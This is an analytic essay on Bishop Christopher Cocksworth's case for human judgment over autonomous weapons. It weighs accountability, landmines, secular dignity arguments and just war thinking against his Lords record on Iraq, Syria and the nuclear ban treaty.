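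If the figures hold in the field, Dear's argument therefore succeeds on narrow questions of recognition, and Cocksworth can no longer argue that the machine is incapable of answering them. He would have to say either that human authorship is worth some loss of life, or that a person who sets tight limits beforehand has already exercised that authorship. The essay does not say which he would choose.

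### Can a minister authorise it?

Cocksworth writes that law, ethics and theology all require someone to be responsible for a lethal decision. The Catholic Herald (2025) raised the usual difficulty of whether the commander, the coder or the corporation would be to blame for an unlawful killing. Lord Houghton had suggested a simpler answer in March 2023, which was that a minister who authorises a tested weapon to act within certain limits is accountable for what follows, as ministers already are when they authorise lethal force.

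Ovink accepted that such a minister would be legally responsible. He had doubts about the testing, which he called "a very big 'if'", and about whether it is fair to hold someone accountable for behaviour they could not reasonably have foreseen. Afina was less troubled and said a human would always be accountable.

In April Houghton moved closer to the bishop's position, saying that nobody can delegate authority or judgment to a machine as they would to a subordinate. He said the minister is "authorising autonomy" and keeps the legal responsibility, so the decision must be based on knowledge of the risks. He and Cocksworth agree that the machine does not judge, but they differ over whether a person must judge at the time of the attack.

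Cocksworth's best answer is that being accountable for a death is different from having decided to kill. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite he neither ordered nor expected. When a minister delegates to a lieutenant, a second person at the scene can see that something is wrong and refuse. Payne told the committee that British forces delegate in this way because commanders expect their subordinates to think somewhat as they do. If a machine replaces the lieutenant, that second person is gone, and the minister, who signed the order months earlier, cannot take his place. Payne also asked what restorative justice could mean after a machine had committed a war crime. A minister can resign or go to prison, but he cannot tell the victims' families why the machine identified their relatives as targets.

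Dear did not think the difference was so great. He said an army could train a machine, set limits on it, check its results and remove it if it performed badly, broadly as it does with a soldier. That describes quite well how an army manages risk, but it leaves out the lieutenant's ability to refuse an order that is within the limits and still wrong.

Landmines are a harder case for Cocksworth. Black observed that no human decides when a mine explodes, yet people broadly accept mines within the existing legal constraints. If laying a mine counts as human control, launching a drone with a narrow list of targets and a ten-minute limit might count too. If it does not, Cocksworth's principle also rules out weapons much older than AI. He asks for "proper levels" of control, which suggests that the amount can vary, but he leaves the details open, so someone could accept his whole essay and still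 disagree with him about Phalanx.

This vagueness helps explain how he and Houghton could put their names to the same inquiry. In the Lords debate of April 2024, Houghton called preserving the pre-eminence of human agency perhaps the committee's most important finding (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). Cocksworth would surely agree. But Houghton also complained of witnesses who turned a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical one of "Gordian complexity". Houghton, who declared that he advised three companies interested in AI for defence, did not want to deny British forces the benefits of what he called "ethical autonomy".

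### Without the theology

Readers who do not believe in God can accept more of Cocksworth's argument than its title suggests. The University of Toronto's summary of Smith's distinction does not rely on a creator. A machine cannot feel shame, explain itself to a widow or serve a sentence, whether or not God made human beings in his image. The claim that people who hand over killing to machines will become worse is a prediction about psychology. Cocksworth offers no evidence for it, but an atheist could find it plausible and look for evidence.

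Secular critics of autonomous weapons also argue from dignity, but their argument differs slightly from his. They say that letting a machine select a soldier as a target violates his dignity, because nobody has considered him as a person before killing him. Boulanin told the committee that this was "highly contested", and a sceptic may reasonably ask whether killing someone with an artillery shell shows him any more respect. Cocksworth reminds readers that the people at risk bear God's image, but most of his essay concerns the dignity of the person who decides. The artillery objection does not apply to that argument, because a person chose to fire the shell.

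An unbeliever loses the reason why the responsibility can never be given up. For Cocksworth it comes from God, so no parliament can vote it away and saving lives cannot justify giving it up. If people invented it, they can presumably revise it, and they might do so for missile defence or for a guard post where the machine had proved itself over many years. The secular version of the argument supports a strong presumption against letting machines decide to kill, with the burden of proof on whoever wants an exception. Dear thought a simulator and enough data could meet that burden.

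## How does he apply just war thinking, and what did he say about war in the Lords?

Cocksworth's argument about judgment and responsibility applies even to a single shot. Near the end of his essay he turns to war as a whole and asks whether AI weapons will "serve the purposes of peace". He divides this into three questions, one for each part of the just war tradition. This moral tradition, Christian in its main Western form, covers when people may go to war, how they may fight and what they owe each other afterwards. Cocksworth credits Nicole Kunkel with putting the questions well but leaves all three unanswered.

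In just war thinking, *jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war, and here Cocksworth asks whether AI weapons will serve the establishment of peace. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct during war. Its main rules are distinction and proportionality, which international humanitarian law has adopted, and he asks whether the weapons will limit and control violence. *Jus post bellum*, which he describes in The Living Church as a more recent reworking of the tradition, concerns the aftermath. He asks whether the weapons will help or hinder "a just and sustainable peace".

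### Peace as the aim of war

His question about going to war is unusual, because most writers treat *jus ad bellum* as a list of conditions. Lord Harries of Pentregarth, a former Bishop of Oxford, gave a standard version in a Lords debate reported in Church Times' *Planes go in, after Parliament votes for military action in Syria* (2015). It requires a just cause, a competent authority and a just intention. The government must have tried every step short of war, and the war must do more good than evil and have a reasonable chance of success.

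Cocksworth draws on Augustine, the North African bishop who wrote about war in the early fifth century, rather than going through the list of just war conditions. Augustine told a Roman general, Boniface, to fight only for the sake of peace and to be a peacemaker even while fighting. Thomas Aquinas set out the conditions of authority, cause and intention about eight hundred years later, and other writers added the other conditions.

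Augustine's question suits weapons better than Harries's conditions, which are for judging a decision to fight on a particular occasion. A drone has no cause or intention, and nobody expects a government to exhaust diplomacy before buying one, so the conditions give little help in judging a weapon before it is used. But one can ask whether owning it will make wars more likely, longer or harder to end.

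However, peace alone is too loose a test. Augustine observed that even robbers want peace, on terms that suit them. An invader who used autonomous drones to conquer a neighbouring country in a week would have established a kind of peace. Cocksworth needs the condition of just cause to rule this out, and he accepts it, since he used several of the traditional just war conditions in the Lords.

### One loitering munition

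Cocksworth gives no example, so this case is invented. Two countries dispute a valley, and the northern one has put an air-defence radar on a bare hillside there. A southern commander launches a loitering munition, set to circle for two hours over an area ten kilometres across and dive on any radar of that type. After ninety minutes the radar's crew drive it into a village, park beside a clinic and switch it on. The munition kills the crew and six patients.

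Whether the weapon limited violence depends on what the commander would have used instead. Boulanin told the committee in March 2023 that military planners hope autonomous weapons will aim more precisely than unguided shells and so need less explosive. Ovink cautioned in the same session that nobody had yet demonstrated such gains. The munition probably saved lives if the alternative was shelling the whole valley, but it made things worse if the alternative was a pilot who would have seen the clinic and turned back. It hit a military target, as the rule of distinction requires, but nobody weighed the patients' lives against the radar, because the radar was nowhere near them when the commander set the limits.

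The question about peace arises earlier, when the southern cabinet is deciding what to send. Ministers had refused to send aircraft because the north might capture a pilot, but they agreed to an unmarked munition because it put none of their own people at risk and they could deny having sent it. Boulanin raised a similar worry, saying that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold of armed conflict because some states might expect an attack by a robot to be harder to trace to them. According to the House of Lords transcript, he immediately added that this is a problem with robots in general. A remotely piloted drone would have tempted the cabinet just as much, so the argument gives no special support to Cocksworth's demand for human control. A lower threshold is not always bad, either. Governments sometimes stay out of wars they ought to join because they fear losing soldiers, and these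 weapons may make it easier for them to defend a besieged town.

After the ceasefire, the patients' families want to know who killed their relatives. Payne told the House of Lords committee in April 2023 that punishment might still be possible, because a company or a government could answer for having developed, bought or fielded the weapon. He had doubts about restorative justice, which usually requires those who did the harm to face the people they harmed and try to repair it. He thought states would have to accept this risk if they used such weapons for anything beyond close-in defence. He also said that outsiders find it very hard to know what a weapon's code permits, and called the radar-hunting Harpy a grey area because it is unclear how far it can carry out a fully autonomous mission. The south could therefore blame a malfunction, and the north would struggle to disprove it.

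The munition's log might also help the families. If the south published it, including the signals detected and the limits the commander had set, they would learn more than most victims of bombing do. They still would not find anyone who had decided that destroying the radar was worth six patients, because nobody made that decision.

The southern defence ministry might later review the campaign and find that its munitions killed fewer civilians per radar than its aircraft did in the last war. Bowman feared this attention to numerical results, and contrasted it with the procedural approach of the just war tradition, in which someone works through distinction and proportionality. The figure is worth having, since some villagers may be alive because of the munitions, but it does not show whether anyone considered the clinic.

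Bowman draws the contrast a little too sharply. Two of Harries's six conditions are about outcomes, since they require that a war do more good than evil and have a reasonable chance of success. To follow the tradition, leaders must forecast results as well as reason properly, and Cocksworth relied on a forecast when he opposed bombing in Syria.

### Iraq and Syria

Cocksworth spoke about war regularly, partly because he led for the bishops on foreign policy, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry, the Rt Revd Dr Christopher Cocksworth*. In September 2014, Parliament debated air strikes in Iraq on the jihadist group Islamic State (also known as ISIL or Daesh). Cocksworth began by citing Bonhoeffer, who had said that when a madman swings an axe in the street, someone must stop him as well as bandage the injured. Cocksworth agreed that Islamic State had to be stopped, but he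 preferred to bind the madman's arms, a narrower aim than the government's, and doubted that force could wipe out an ideology.

He then asked how Britain would avoid becoming another madman with an axe. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry on ISIS and UK Military Action in Iraq* (2014) records him asking how ministers would assess, "in the heat of a long battle", whether their cause and intention were still justifiable. He asked the same about limited objectives, proportionate means and the lives of non-combatants. So he expected leaders to keep applying the tests throughout a war. This fits his later concern about human control of weapons, though he did not make the connection.

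In December 2015 the Commons voted by a majority of 174 to extend the strikes to Syria. Pattison (2015), in *The ethics of British intervention in Syria*, complained that most of the MPs' speeches were badly reasoned, and recommended just war theory as the most helpful framework. The bishops in the Lords used it but disagreed about the strikes. Justin Welby, the Archbishop of Canterbury, thought the strikes met the criteria but said that this was not enough. Harries accepted that they had a just cause, legitimate authority and right intention, but doubted whether they met his other three conditions.

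Cocksworth sided with Harries and focused on the chance of success. According to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry speaks in Lords debate on action against ISIL* (2015), he argued that bombing was virtually certain to cause collateral damage, so the prospect of success had to be high enough to offset it. He did not think it was, because the RAF had worked with a government and its army in Iraq but had no such partner in Syria, and the Vienna talks on a transitional government had only just begun. He also counted what he called ideological damage. Civilian deaths would help Islamic State's propagandists, and any Western attack would fit their story of Western aggression.

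He was only partly right. Islamic State lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019 to Kurdish-led ground forces supported by coalition aircraft. Air power alone was not enough, as he had argued, but a partner on the ground did emerge, and it took the territory without the political settlement he had wanted to wait for.

He told the Lords that "there is no such thing as a perfectly surgical strike from the air". Supporters of AI weapons might answer that better targeting could bring strikes closer to that standard. If so, his point about civilian deaths would be weaker, but better targeting would not have supplied a partner in Syria or changed what Sunni Muslims thought of British bombing. After the liberation of Mosul, he also put written questions to ministers, some of which appear in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of St Albans asks Government about use of British-built military hardware*.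 He asked for an estimate of the civilians killed, whether Britain would investigate deaths from coalition strikes it had taken part in, and how it would evaluate the use of air power in crowded areas.

### The duty to rebuild

In January 2017 Cocksworth visited Baghdad and Irbil with a World Council of Churches delegation. He told peers the next month that the trip was uncomfortable for a British person because the minorities he met felt strongly that Britain shared the blame for the chaos in Iraq. In the same speech, he asked the government to commit to "a just peace for all Syria's people" and to an international coalition for reconstruction (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Bishop of Coventry debates involving the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office*).

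That November, in a debate on the size of the armed forces, he turned this into a general principle, arguing that a country which takes part in a conflict acquires a moral responsibility to help rebuild the cities, societies and institutions that the fighting has wrecked. He also argued that reconstruction belongs in the security budget because it helps to prevent the next war.

His example came from 1945, when the Allied occupation authorities put a British officer named Gwillym Williams in charge of building in Kiel, a German port devastated by Allied bombers. Kiel's mayor was deeply moved to learn that Williams came from Coventry, and urged his city to reach out to Coventry. Coventry's Lord Mayor visited in 1947, and Cocksworth had just helped celebrate the friendship's seventieth anniversary. He admitted that Mosul was very different from Kiel, but thought the problem of breaking a cycle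 of violence was similar. Earl Howe, the minister, promised to write to him about the ministry's contribution and said that post-war aftercare was mainly a matter of overseas aid, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Coventry*.

The story complicates Payne's worry about restorative justice. Cocksworth does not suggest that Williams had bombed Kiel or that the mayor had bombed Coventry, yet their cities became friends. Two officials could presumably do the same after a war fought largely by machines. But Williams was in Kiel because Britain had occupied that part of Germany. A country that launches munitions from across a border may have nobody in the ruined town when the war ends, and its voters may feel that rebuilding is someone else's responsibility. The same is true of missiles, so the duty to rebuild that Cocksworth describes falls mainly on governments, whatever weapons they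 use.

### The nuclear ban treaty

On 21 January 2021, the day before the UN Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force, Cocksworth asked the government for its view of the treaty. Lord Ahmad, the Foreign Office minister, said Britain would not sign because it preferred gradual disarmament under the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cocksworth replied that the new treaty would be a reality whether Britain liked it or not. He cited the UN Secretary-General's view that it was "a further pillar of the disarmament regime" and asked whether Britain would at least attend the first meeting of its members as an observer, as Sweden and Switzerland planned to. Ahmad repeated that Britain would not support, sign or ratify the treaty. Britain did not attend the meeting, which took place in Vienna in June 2022.

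This is the closest he came in the Lords to the questions he later asked about AI, because he was discussing a kind of weapon rather than a particular war. He wanted Britain to engage with states that had gone further, but he did not ask it to sign the treaty or disarm by itself. It would be consistent for him to want the same in the talks on autonomous weapons, and he seemed to be leaning that way in June 2023, when he told a witness that voluntary guidelines needed "something weightier". But he has not called for a ban on autonomous weapons, and the parallel is imperfect because the objection to a nuclear weapon is what it does to a city, however carefully a person decides to use it.

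### Military AI in the chamber

Cocksworth seems never to have spoken about military AI in the House of Lords chamber. Parallel Parliament lists ten contributions from late in his membership, between February 2022 and June 2023. They include speeches and questions on Ukraine, tactical nuclear weapons and free speech at universities, but nothing on AI. The Bishop of Oxford asked the government about the ethics of autonomous weapons that target people in 2022, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022). When the Lords debated the committee's report in April 2024, Cocksworth could not speak because he was no longer a member.

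Helen-Ann Hartley, the Bishop of Newcastle, was the bishop who brought just war thinking into that debate, in a speech reported by Church Times (2024). Her views are her own. She described a two-part tradition in which politicians make sure that a war is just and the armed forces then fight it by just means. She said AI opens possibilities "that cannot be refused" but also brings risks that nobody should ignore. She mainly feared that people would shift the moral burden of killing on to a system with "no moral capacity and too much opacity".

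She illustrated her point with a database that had identified 37,000 potential targets and an intelligence officer who said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Both details match press reports that month about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Lavender recommended targets and people approved them, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The example still supports her point, because the officer found that the machine had made killing easier even though a human decision was formally part of the process.

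In other respects Hartley was more hopeful than Cocksworth. According to Church in Parliament, she thought well-designed autonomous weapons could strengthen the moral side of just war by reducing or even eliminating collateral damage. She wanted the armed forces to name and explain their values and build them into the weapons' command and control, and she wanted virtue to inform the weapons' development as well as their use. Cocksworth thinks moral judgment belongs to beings made in God's image, so he would probably doubt that much of it can be translated into software. He might accept her proposal if it meant that virtuous people should write the weapon's limits and stay in charge of it. Hartley did not discuss what a country owes its former enemies after the fighting, a subject Cocksworth had been raising with ministers since at least 2017.
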